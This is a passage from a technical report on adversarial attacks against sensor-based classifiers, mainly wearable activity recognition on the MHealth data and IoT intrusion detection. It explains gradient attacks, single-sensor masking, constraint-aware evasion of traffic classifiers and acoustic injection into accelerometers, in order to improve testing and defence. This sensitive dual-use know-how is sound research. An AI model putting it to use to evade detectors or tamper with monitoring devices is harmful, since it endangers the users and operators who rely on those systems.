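# Attacks on individual sensors and features of sensor-based classifiers: how to assess them and defend against them

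## Sensor-based classifiers and how they are attacked

A sensor-based classifier takes measurements from one or more sensors and assigns them to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a fitness band might label ten seconds of movement as walking or cycling, and a monitor might use a pump's vibration to classify the pump as healthy or worn. The makers of a classifier usually train a machine-learning model on labelled recordings instead of writing rules by hand.

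Sensor-based classifiers take their input from devices that are often placed where strangers can reach them. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) point out in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* that an attacker may find it easy to reach a sensor placed near people, search it for weaknesses or replace it with another. An attacker who takes over one sensor can alter the classifier's input without touching the model, the server or the other sensors. How much this changes the classifier's decision depends on what that sensor contributes to it.

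### From a movement to a label

A motion sensor strapped to a walking person's ankle measures a physical quantity, the ankle's acceleration. A transducer turns the acceleration into an electrical signal. In a common type of accelerometer, a tiny suspended mass shifts and changes a capacitance. A digitiser then samples the signal at fixed intervals and rounds each sample to one of a limited number of levels. For example, a 12-bit digitiser that spans four times the acceleration of gravity (4 g) has 4,096 levels about 0.001 g apart, and finer detail is lost.

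Software on the device controls the sampling. *A Physiological Sensor-Based Android Application Synchronized with a Driving Simulator* describes a software library for the Shimmer family of research wearables. The library sets the sampling rate and the accelerometer's range, and handles the Bluetooth connection to a phone. A wrong value for either setting distorts every later reading from that device. The phone often serves as a gateway, relaying data between the sensors and a remote server. In *PhysioDroid*, a health-monitoring system, the phone collects readings from a wearable, shows them to the user and forwards them to remote storage.

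Banos, Villalonga and colleagues (2015), in *Design, implementation and validation of a novel open framework for agile development*, divide the remaining steps, which are all arithmetic, into preprocessing, segmentation, feature extraction and classification. Their activity recogniser skips preprocessing to avoid removing useful information. It cuts the acceleration signals into two-second windows of consecutive readings, each of which is classified as a unit. For each channel (one stream of numbers, such as the x-axis of the ankle accelerometer), it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum over the window. Three devices with three axes each give nine channels and so 36 features, which are the classifier's actual inputs. A decision tree then produces the label by comparing features with thresholds in sequence.

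The choice of features determines how much a single reading matters. At 50 readings per second, a two-second window holds 100 readings, so one false reading that is 100 units too high raises the mean by only one unit, but it may alone determine the maximum.

Other designs skip the feature calculation. Kurniawan and colleagues feed raw readings into a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. Each raw value is then a feature, and training determines what the network extracts from it.

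### The MHealth data

Both systems use the MHealth dataset, which is the running example in the rest of this report. Ten volunteers wore Shimmer2 devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle while doing twelve activities. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MHEALTH* (2014) page, they stood, sat, lay down, walked, climbed stairs, cycled, jogged and ran for a minute each, and did twenty repetitions each of waist bends, arm raises, knee bends and jumps. The devices recorded 23 channels at 50 readings a second.

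| Device | What it measures | Data columns | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Acceleration (3 axes), electrocardiogram (2 leads) | 1–5 | 5 |
| Left ankle | Acceleration, rate of turn, magnetic field (3 axes each) | 6–14 | 9 |
| Right wrist | Acceleration, rate of turn, magnetic field (3 axes each) | 15–23 | 9 |

(The repository's own column list prints 13 where 12 belongs, which matters to anyone who selects the ankle channels by number.)

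In their attack experiments, Kurniawan and colleagues use windows of 500 readings, or ten seconds. With all 23 channels, a window contains 11,500 numbers, 4,500 of them from the ankle device. The researchers trained the classifier on eight of the volunteers and kept the last two for the attacks. Percentages based on only two people are weak evidence, and this limits every result on this dataset.

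### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For an original input x with correct label y, the classifier f gives f(x) = y. The attacker adds a change δ, aiming for f(x + δ) ≠ y. For images, researchers commonly also require that a person not notice the change. Nobody looks at the raw output of an ankle magnetometer. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (Xu and Li, 2026) replaces that requirement with feasibility, meaning that the attacker must be able to produce the altered input through the physical world, the device or the communication protocol.

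Without some limit on δ the definition is empty, because an attacker who may rewrite the entire input can simply submit a recording of something else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begin by fixing a set S of allowed changes. This set is the attack budget, and any claim that a classifier is robust is a claim about one particular S. Two kinds of budget recur in the literature:

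- A bounded attack may change every feature, each by at most ε. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change.
- A sparse attack may change at most k features, each by any amount. In symbols, ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, where ‖δ‖₀ counts the features that change.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) contrasts two attacks on image classifiers. Its own attack changed every pixel slightly. Another group's attack used printed, patterned spectacle frames to defeat face recognition, so it could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount. Taking over the ankle device is much more like the spectacle-frame attack, because the attacker can write any values that the data format and basic plausibility permit to nine channels but cannot change the other fourteen. Sensors that a single break-in would compromise together, such as those in the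 ankle device, form a risk group.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "walking" for a person who is raising their arms. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. It is hard to interpret without knowing the aim, because with twelve activities an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of eleven labels and a targeted attacker with only one.

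Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only observe its outputs or train a substitute. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* calls partial knowledge "gray-box" and describes two black-box routes. The attacker can query the target repeatedly and adjust the input based on its outputs, or build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) studied the second route for activity recognition, where the substitute may use a different learning algorithm and architecture from the target. Keeping the model secret is therefore weaker protection than it seems. White-box tests remain the right default for a defender because they come closest to the worst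 case.

### Gradient attacks

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients of the loss, as training does. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the output of a model with parameters θ and input x moves away from the correct label y. In training, the gradient shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and the parameters are adjusted to lower it. An attacker keeps θ fixed, computes the gradient with respect to x, and adjusts x to raise the loss.

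Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, the largest change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss.

For example, suppose a linear classifier outputs "running" whenever 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is above zero, and the input (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.1 each and raises x₂ by 0.1. The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 to −0.05, so the label changes.

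Goodfellow and colleagues generalise this. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attack that changes each input by at most ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. On a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

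For a curved function, one long step can overshoot, since the gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. The repeated version takes short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here t is the step number and Π is the projection, which moves the input back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes it outside the budget. For a bounded attack, this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues described the method in this clipped form. Mądry and colleagues treat it as projected gradient descent (PGD), which is now its usual name. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that class.

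If PGD finds an adversarial example, the classifier is vulnerable, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjecture that other methods that use only gradients will not do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs under a bounded perturbation budget, and they acknowledge that isolated inputs with much higher loss may exist.

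### An attack from one sensor

To describe an attacker who holds only some of the features, Kurniawan and colleagues use a mask B, a list with one entry per feature. The entry is 1 where the attacker controls the feature and 0 elsewhere. The altered input is

x′ = x + B∘δ

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so the zeros in B cancel any change outside the attacker's reach. For the ankle device, B is 1 in columns 6 to 14 of the MHealth data and 0 in the other fourteen, at every reading in the window. The mask fits into a gradient attack in the same way: multiply each step by B before taking it.

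In the three-feature example, an attacker who controls only x₂ can lower the score by 0.1 when ε is 0.1, which does not change the label. To flip it, they must move x₂ by more than 0.3. An attacker who controls only x₁ must move it by just over 0.15. The linear rule also gives a rough estimate for the full MHealth window. If the weights are of similar size throughout, changing the ankle's 4,500 numbers shifts the score by 39% as much as changing all 11,500 at the same ε, so the attacker needs changes about 2.6 times as large to get the same shift. Someone who owns the device outright can often make changes that large.

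The harder obstacle is that the gradient depends on the whole input, including the chest and wrist readings, which this attacker cannot see even with white-box access to the model. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore train a second network in advance, a generator G, which takes only the visible readings B∘x and outputs the change to make. Training G requires plausible values for the hidden sensors, which they get from an estimator fitted to other people's recordings. With this approach, an attacker who controls only the ankle device can often make the classifier output a chosen label.

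The mask needs more care when features are computed from sensor readings. If the classifier uses the mean and maximum of an ankle channel as features, B is 1 for both, but the attacker cannot set them independently because the mean of a set of readings cannot exceed its maximum. A feature that combines ankle and wrist readings is only partly under the attacker's control.

### Faults, drift and attacks

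Wrong or unfamiliar readings also occur without an attack. A sensor fault is a failure of the device, such as an accelerometer that sticks at one value. Xu and Li define natural drift as harmless change over time in the device, its surroundings or the behaviour it measures. For example, the sensor ages, the temperature shifts or the wearer's habits change. They separate drift from inputs that the training data never covered, such as readings from a new type of device. An attack differs from all of these because someone chooses the readings to make the model fail.

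Banos and colleagues saw errors without any attack when they tested their activity recogniser on five new volunteers. It labelled some people's abrupt movements while seated as bending forward or raising their arms. It also confused walking, jogging and running because people kept different paces. In a security log, those labels might well have looked like tampering.

Xu and Li stress that a high suspicion score is not enough to identify the cause, and that an attacker may disguise an attack as drift. When the cause is unclear, they recommend low-effort checks, such as taking another sample or comparing several sources, before cutting off a device.

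For testing, though, faults and attacks differ greatly. Random errors raise the classifier's score through some features and lower it through others, so much of the effect cancels, whereas an attacker chooses errors that push the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added and then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, against 89.4% for a similar network with ordinary training, so the noise gave almost no protection. A classifier that copes with noisy or failing sensors may still fail under a competent attack.

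Faults and attacks also spread differently. Two accelerometers rarely fail at the same time by chance, and designers who add spare sensors rely on that. Kurniawan and colleagues assume that an attacker can compromise every sensor that shares a vulnerability, and three devices of the same make running the same software may well share one.

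## Why tests built for images do not carry over to sensor features

Researchers developed PGD and most related attacks on images, and the standard robustness tests still rely on facts about images. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) point out that these tests assume an attacker can change every input freely and independently of the others. This is nearly true for a digital photograph. Each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, and any grid of such numbers is a valid image, even if it shows only static.

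Unlike pixels, the 36 features in Banos and colleagues' activity recogniser resemble tabular data, which consists of rows of named quantities such as a person's age, income and postcode. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) points out that the columns of a table are not interchangeable in the way pixels are. An attack on tabular data also has to follow rules that images satisfy automatically.

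### Units

A bounded budget, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, limits the change to every input by the same number, ε. On an image, a limit of 8 brightness levels means the same thing at every pixel. Sensor features have no common unit, so testers usually rescale them first, often by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a temperature feature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and a heart-rate feature has one of 15 beats a minute, then ε = 0.1 lets the attacker change the temperature by up to 0.5 °C and the heart rate by up to 1.5 beats a minute. There is no reason to think those two changes are equally hard to produce or equally suspicious.

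The effect of ε also depends on how the features are scaled. Another common method maps a feature's smallest training value to 0 and its largest to 1. If the training temperatures run from 10 to 40 °C, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 3 °C. If the training data also contain a single faulty reading of 310 °C, the same ε allows a change of 30 °C. Readers therefore need to know the scaling to interpret a robustness result at ε = 0.1.

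Categorical features add to the problem because classifiers usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. The network protocols TCP and UDP, for example, might be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) stresses that categorical features need different handling from numerical ones. A gradient attack that ignores the difference can produce (0.9, 0.1, 0), which does not represent any protocol.

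One remedy is to limit the change to each feature separately, in physical units (|δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ), based on what the attacker could plausibly do to that sensor. Another is to count the changed features instead of measuring the size of the changes. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) recommends counting because differences in scale between features distort the other usual measures of distance. Sheatsley and colleagues also recommend counting, and add that outside images, knowing which features an attacker can change is more informative than knowing how far the attacker could move all of them.

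Counting features also misjudges the attacker's effort when several features come from one device. In the 36-feature recogniser, a single break-in at the ankle exposes twelve features, while changing one ankle feature and one wrist feature takes two break-ins. The number of risk groups is a better measure of effort.

### Visibility

For images, a small ε is a proxy for a change that a person would not notice. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, call imperceptibility irrelevant to the network traffic of small connected devices, because no person perceives that traffic.

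Some researchers have tried to adapt the idea of imperceptibility to tabular data. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* considers an expert who reviews loan applications and looks mainly at a few columns, such as income. It multiplies each change by the importance of its feature before measuring the overall size, so large changes to neglected columns count as hard to see. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes seven properties that an imperceptible attack on a table should have.

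In most sensor systems, software screens the inputs, and what it catches depends on its checks. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be caught. A heart rate that climbs from 70 to 120 during exercise looks normal, while a temperature of 21.003 °C is clearly wrong if the thermometer reports only whole degrees. It is more useful to require that the altered input pass every check the system runs.

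### Access

The pixels of a photograph all come from one camera, so an attacker who can edit the file can edit any of them. Sensor features often come from devices that an attacker would have to compromise separately, and some features depend on events the attacker cannot control. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of round-trip time, which depends on the network as well as the sender.

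Several groups have worked out this division for intrusion detection, where a classifier labels network traffic as harmless or malicious. The classifier's input is usually a flow, the series of packets that two machines exchange in one connection, summarised as a few dozen features. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) sorts the features of four public datasets by what the sender can change. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) do the same for their own 13 features, which appear in the last row.

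| Dataset or study | Features | Directly changeable | Indirectly changeable | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| Debicha and colleagues | 13 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A sender directly chooses how many packets and bytes to send, but can change the number of packets per second only by changing the packet count or the duration. The other machine determines how many bytes come back. An image-style attack that changes all 83 features of RT-IoT2022 independently therefore assumes the attacker can freely set 56 features that they cannot.

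### Which inputs can exist

A validity constraint is a rule that every genuine input satisfies. The simplest is a range. An accelerometer set to measure up to 2 g in either direction cannot report 3 g. Physical quantities also have a limited rate of change. A thermometer in a heavy metal housing cannot warm by 10 °C between readings a second apart. Other rules connect channels. The three axes of an accelerometer at rest must satisfy √(x² + y² + z²) ≈ 1 g in any orientation, so an attacker who changes only x breaks the rule.

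Features computed from the same readings constrain one another more tightly than pixels do. If a person lies still for a two-second window, one acceleration channel might have a minimum of 9.78, a mean of 9.80 and a maximum of 9.82 m/s². The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 might raise the minimum to 9.88 and lower the maximum to 9.72. No attacker tampering with the ankle sensor could produce this input, because a minimum cannot exceed the maximum of the same readings. The standard deviation also cannot exceed half the gap between minimum and maximum, which is 0.02 here, so an attack that adds 0.1 to the standard deviation alone would also produce an impossible input.

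The features of a network flow are also linked by arithmetic. Debicha and colleagues describe a device that sends a packet every second and an attacker who stretches the interval to 1.1 seconds. If the flow has ten packets, its duration grows from 9 to 9.9 seconds and its rate must fall from 1.11 to 1.01 packets per second. No real ten-packet flow has both the new duration and the old rate. Packet counts also limit byte counts, since every packet carries at least a header and has a maximum length.

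*Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) requires altered traffic to be coherent as well as valid, meaning that it must still carry out its attack. For example, some attacks overload a server by sending packets in quick succession, and the shortest gap between packets helps to reveal them. A flow whose shortest gap exceeds its longest is impossible, and therefore invalid. Raising the shortest gap to just below the longest keeps the flow valid but makes it too slow to overload a server, so a classifier is right to label it harmless.

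This second requirement mostly does not apply to an attacker who has taken over a sensor, because a forged ankle reading only has to change the label. Studies of traffic may therefore overstate how much such rules would hinder an attacker targeting a wearable or an industrial monitor.

### How often image attacks break the rules

Sheatsley and colleagues measured this on NSL-KDD, a set of network records descended from a 1999 competition, and on a dataset describing genuine and phishing websites. Their program derived the rules by starting with every possible rule of a certain form and deleting any that a real record broke. For example, if secure-shell logins never run over UDP in the data, a rule against that combination survives. This left 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the websites.

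They then ran PGD in steps of 0.01 on the scaled features. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of its adversarial examples broke a rule, and in the worst case 82% did. They had chosen the loosest form of rule to favour the attacker. Rules learned from data also reject some genuine inputs. When the rules were learned from the training records alone, 1.7% of the genuine network test records and 0.45% of the website ones broke at least one.

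Sheatsley and colleagues next used a solver to try to repair the invalid examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. Accuracy under attack rose by as much as 34% on the phishing data, and they conclude that the constraints themselves make a classifier more robust. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because they counted any example that the solver could not repair as correctly classified, and the solver failed on about 40% of the PGD examples in the phishing data.

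Grini and colleagues ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and found a similar share of invalid records, up to 80.3%. Their filter rounds yes-or-no features to 0 or 1 and checks that each record has exactly one protocol and that its service and connection flags fit that protocol. It does not check whether byte counts fit packet counts, so the true share of impossible flows could be higher. For most attacks, filtering cut severity, their measure of an attack's effect, by 52.49% to 99.84%. Against a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from both), PGD's severity fell from 53.80 to 1.70.

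These figures show that image attacks fit network data badly, but they are much weaker evidence that network classifiers are safe, because the filter of Grini and colleagues discards invalid examples without letting the attack try again. In their own tests against a nearest-neighbour classifier, the severity of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few influential features at a time, rose from 35.39 to 44.13 after filtering. Sheatsley and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own attack, which changes one feature at a time. At ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD.

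An attack that changes fewer features has fewer chances to violate a relation between features. An attacker who controls one sensor can change only that sensor's features, so constraints that stop PGD may do little to stop this attacker.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

A competent attacker would build the rules into the search. *FENCE* (2019) does this for a classifier of malicious web domains. It sorts related features into families, each with one representative, such as the number of connections. The gradient step changes the representative, and an update function then recalculates the minimum, maximum and average that depend on it. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also recalculates dependent features, in an attack that seeks a single change that works on many inputs. It claims that no earlier attack of this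 type on intrusion detectors had preserved the exact mathematical relations between features.

Debicha and colleagues assume a still weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the target model and trains a substitute on similar traffic. The attacker can change only the flow's duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. The attack moves these features towards their averages in harmless traffic, trying each of the seven combinations of the three features at up to ten step sizes. It changes any value outside the permitted range to the nearest valid one.

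The attack was tested on Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, two datasets recorded on testbeds of connected devices. All the classifiers scored above 90% before the attack. Afterwards, they detected on average between 49% and 64% of the malicious flows, depending on the classifier. One classifier, built with the decision-tree method XGBoost, went from detecting every distributed denial-of-service flow in Bot-IoT to detecting 14%. The average change in duration was at most 1.17 seconds. The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because attacker and defender each received half of the same dataset, and a real outsider would rarely have data that matched the defender's so closely.

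The attack of Vitorino and colleagues learns which values and combinations of values occur in each class of traffic, and keeps its changes within them. It uses only the model's predictions. On IoT-23, a dataset recorded from real devices infected with malware, all four classifiers scored over 99% without an attack, but the lowest accuracy on malicious flows under attack was 68.35%. On Bot-IoT, the lowest was 26.04%.

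When the classifiers had to name the type of malicious traffic, the attack's goal made a large difference. On Bot-IoT, two of the classifiers fell to about 65% under untargeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success. The same classifiers kept 87.50% and 97.14% when the attack had to produce the label "harmless". In intrusion detection, only a "harmless" label lets an attack through unnoticed, so an untargeted success rate can exaggerate the danger.

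Constraints limit attacks but do not prevent them. In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley et al. enforced the constraints at every step of the attack and found that valid inputs sometimes formed small, isolated groups that the attack could not leave in small steps. Debicha et al. and Vitorino et al. still found successful attacks using simple searches that needed no gradients.

### From altered features to a real signal

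An attack may satisfy every listed constraint and still produce feature values that could not physically occur. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* acknowledges this limit in its own attack. The attack alters only features classed as changeable, but it can still produce a fractional number of packets or a byte count that contradicts the mean packet length, and nothing ensures that the altered flow still does harm. The paper describes its results as reflecting a real attacker's abilities more closely than unconstrained tests do, but less closely than a test with actual traffic would.

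Researchers cannot always send the traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues explain that some public datasets contain only the computed features, and it may be impossible to reconstruct the packets from them. They instead keep every feature within the range already observed for its class. This is a reasonable approximation, but a flow can have every feature in range and still fail as an attack.

For a captured sensor the problem has a cleaner solution, because the attacker writes readings and the system's own software computes the features. A tester can do the same. If r is the window of readings, φ the feature calculation and B the mask of readings that the attacker controls, the altered input is

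x′ = φ(r + B∘δ)

The tester searches over δ, the changes to the readings. The minimum in x′ cannot exceed the maximum, because both come from the same readings, so the tester only has to enforce range, rate of change and relations between channels separately. The gradient passes through φ by the chain rule. With 100 readings in the window, the mean passes a hundredth of its gradient to each reading, while the maximum passes all of its gradient to the largest. A decision tree such as the one Banos and colleagues used has no useful gradient, so the tester has to search by trial and error, as Debicha and colleagues did. Where successive windows overlap, the tester has to search over them together, because a forged reading in the overlap appears in both.

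An attacker who acts on the surroundings without touching the device faces more limits. Xu and Li note that a physical attack must be captured by the real sensor and survive its processing, and that a change that exists only in rescaled features matters little for security. Radio signals, for instance, change on their way to the receiver, which complicates the attacks on wireless sensing discussed later.

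### What this means for tests and defences

An image-style test can overstate the risk to a sensor-based classifier by changing features that the attacker cannot reach or creating inputs that cannot exist. It can also understate the risk by keeping every change below a small ε, because an attacker who controls a sensor can report any value in its range. A classifier that withstands all changes in a set S also withstands every valid change in S, but this protects it against a real attacker only if S contains the changes that attacker can make. A small ε excludes most of the changes an attacker could make through a captured sensor.

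The same mistakes can affect training, because many defenders add adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Vitorino and colleagues warn that impossible examples train a model on traffic that will never occur, and may harm its accuracy on ordinary traffic. They instead added one realistic variation of each malicious flow. On the Bot-IoT dataset, in the simpler task of separating harmless from malicious traffic, three of their four classifiers then stayed above 97% under attack. But the same method generated both the training variations and the attacks, so the result may not extend to other attacks.

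*Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Li and Zhang, 2026) compared training with unconstrained examples to training with valid ones. At three increasing attack sizes, attacks succeeded 22.1%, 37.6% and 55.4% of the time after training with unconstrained examples, and 9.6%, 17.8% and 28.3% of the time after training with valid ones. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the paper's tables give conflicting accuracies for what appear to be the same conditions. The method that used valid examples also included other improvements, and the test attacks obeyed the same constraints as those examples.

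Defences differ too. Some image defences smooth the picture by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours, or compress it so that fine detail disappears. To the extent that these defences work, they do so because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object and so carry much of the same information. In the MHealth file, column 14 holds a magnetic-field reading from the ankle and column 15 an acceleration from the wrist, so their average is meaningless. The order of the columns is also arbitrary, and changing it would change the result of smoothing without changing anything about the person.

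The useful redundancy in a sensor system is between devices. When a person jogs, the chest, wrist and ankle all move in rhythm, so a wrist device that reports stillness is suspect. Later sections describe consistency tests based on this. Extra devices cost money to install and maintain, and the redundancy helps only if one break-in cannot compromise all the devices.

Methods that detect tampering in images may also work less well on sensor data. Some train a model to reconstruct normal inputs and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is bad. Xu and Li caution that this approach can be stable on images yet react strongly to ordinary changes in an industrial process, such as a new operating speed.

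Defenders of a sensor system can inspect the devices that supply its data, an advantage they lack with a finished photograph. If a thermometer is suspect, a technician can compare it with a trusted one, check its software or replace it, and the system can often run without it in the meantime. A test should record which device an attack used, as well as whether the label changed, so that a technician knows which device to check.

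### Where the contrast weakens

An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker or the spectacle frames described earlier, puts arbitrary values into one region of an image, unlike attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. A captured sensor does much the same, so methods designed against patches are a better starting point for sensor defenders than those designed against a small ε.

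The main difference is that an image patch can be almost anywhere. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 193² = 37,249 possible positions in an image of 224 by 224, and a defence must handle all of them. MHealth has three devices in known columns, so a defender can examine attacks on each device separately. This also changes the counting in the guarantees described in a later section.

Neighbouring readings in a time series are related, as neighbouring pixels are in an image. At 50 readings a second, one ankle reading is a good predictor of the next, so smoothing over time can remove an isolated false spike. Smoothing will not remove a false signal that is itself smooth, and someone who controls the device for the whole window can produce one.

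Sensor classifiers also differ in how many inputs they take. *Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (McCarthy, 2023) found that attacks on network traffic models with fewer features tended to need larger, more noticeable changes. This fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which tiny changes to many inputs add up. A recogniser with 36 features therefore gains some protection, but the network that Kurniawan and colleagues attacked gains none because it takes 11,500 raw readings, nearly fifteen times as many inputs as a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit.

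Finally, a camera is also a sensor. *NetDiffuser* (2026) follows common usage in calling computer vision an unconstrained domain, which is accurate for someone editing an image file. But an attacker who puts a sticker in front of a camera faces physical constraints, because the sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. A building monitor that combines a camera with thermometers needs a patch test for stickers in the camera's view. It also needs a test in which the attacker controls the whole camera, because anyone who takes over its software can change every pixel.

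## Establishing which readings an attacker can see and change

Before testing a classifier, a defender has to decide what the simulated attacker can do. Which readings the attacker can change, and by how much, depends on the devices, the links between them and the people who can get near them. Xu and Li consider a label such as "white-box" insufficient on its own, and ask researchers to state what the attacker can learn, which interfaces they can query, what they can manipulate and what counts as success.

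### Writing down the threat

The first step is to list every sensor, its channels, and everything that handles its readings on the way to the classifier. Suppose the three MHealth devices send their readings by Bluetooth to a phone, which relays them to a server that runs the classifier. The list would have 23 channels, three devices, three radio links, a phone and a server.

For each item, the defender works out which channels an attacker would gain by taking it over, and those channels form a risk group. Shared properties also create risk groups. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024) suggest in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples* that one attacker might compromise sensors in the same place, sensors of the same kind, or devices with the same operating system. A shared supplier, update server or power line can also let one attacker compromise several sensors or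 devices.

Risk groups overlap. The ankle accelerometer belongs to the ankle device's group of nine channels and to the phone's group of 23. If all three devices use the same accelerometer chip, the ankle accelerometer also belongs to a group of nine acceleration channels.

For each group, the defender records four things:

- **Read:** which true readings the attacker can see.
- **Write:** which readings the attacker can change.
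- **Precision:** whether the attacker can set an exact value, shift a reading by a roughly known amount, or only disturb it.
- **Timing:** when access could begin, how long it could last, and how much of a window the attacker sees before having to act.

The mask B of Kurniawan and colleagues covers both reading and writing. Some routes give only one of the two abilities, so it is better to use two masks. If R marks the readable readings and W the writable ones, the altered input is

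x′ = x + W∘G(R∘x)

where G again chooses the change from what the attacker can see. Someone who intercepts unencrypted messages from the ankle device but cannot forge them has R = 1 for its nine channels and W = 0 everywhere. Electronics can also leak readings without any message being intercepted. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, describe how researchers inferred keystrokes from a touchscreen's electromagnetic emissions. Reading alone changes no label, but it can guide an attacker who has a separate way to write.

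In the opposite case, an attacker plays sound at a motion sensor and has R = 0. They have to choose the change in advance or base it on what they can see the wearer doing.

If someone enters "no" in this record without checking, every later test will omit the channels that entry covers, so an unknown entry should count as "yes" until someone has checked it. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend keeping the work manageable by concentrating on the groups most likely to be compromised and on the pairs of classes that the application must tell apart.

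### Altered software, hardware and messages

An attacker who controls the ankle device's software can read and change all nine of its channels. Kurniawan and colleagues cite Jiska Classen and colleagues' 2018 analysis of a fitness tracker as evidence that such tampering is possible. Secure boot and signed firmware reduce the risk by making a device refuse software that its maker has not approved, but they do not remove flaws in the approved software.

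Altering hardware usually requires physical access, for example during repair or shipping. How precisely the attacker can control the readings depends on the alteration. A changed amplifier component might scale every reading by the same factor, while an added chip could replace readings with any values the attacker chooses. Signing the software does not prevent this, because the unmodified software still passes its checks and reports the false values. A supplier who alters a whole batch creates a risk group that extends across many wearers.

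A third way to see or change readings is through the messages that carry them. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists fake data and replayed messages among the threats to connected sensors. Encryption limits what an eavesdropper can read. An authentication code, which only the holder of a secret key can compute, exposes a forged message, and a counter inside the message exposes a replayed one.

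Bluetooth protection ends at the phone, however. An intruder on the phone can rewrite all 23 channels unless each device also authenticates its readings to the server. This intruder may also be stronger than the attacker in Kurniawan and colleagues' experiments, whose change at any moment depends only on readings up to that moment. If the phone uploads ten seconds of data at a time, the intruder can see the whole window before altering its first reading.

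### Interference with the sensor itself

Some attacks make the sensor produce a false reading before any software processes it, so encryption and signed firmware do not stop them. Xiao and colleagues divide the weaknesses that allow this into two types. A sensor may respond to the right kind of stimulus outside its intended range, as when a microphone made for audible sound picks up ultrasound. It may also respond to the wrong kind of stimulus, as when a microphone picks up laser light.

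The tiny mass inside an accelerometer sits on springs and vibrates strongly at certain frequencies. Sound at one of these frequencies can move it. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, model the result as

measured acceleration = true acceleration + A·cos(2πFt + φ)

where A is the strength of the interference inside the sensor, F its frequency and φ its phase. This vibration is much faster than human movement, so a well-designed chip filters it out. Trippel and colleagues identified two design flaws that let its effects through:

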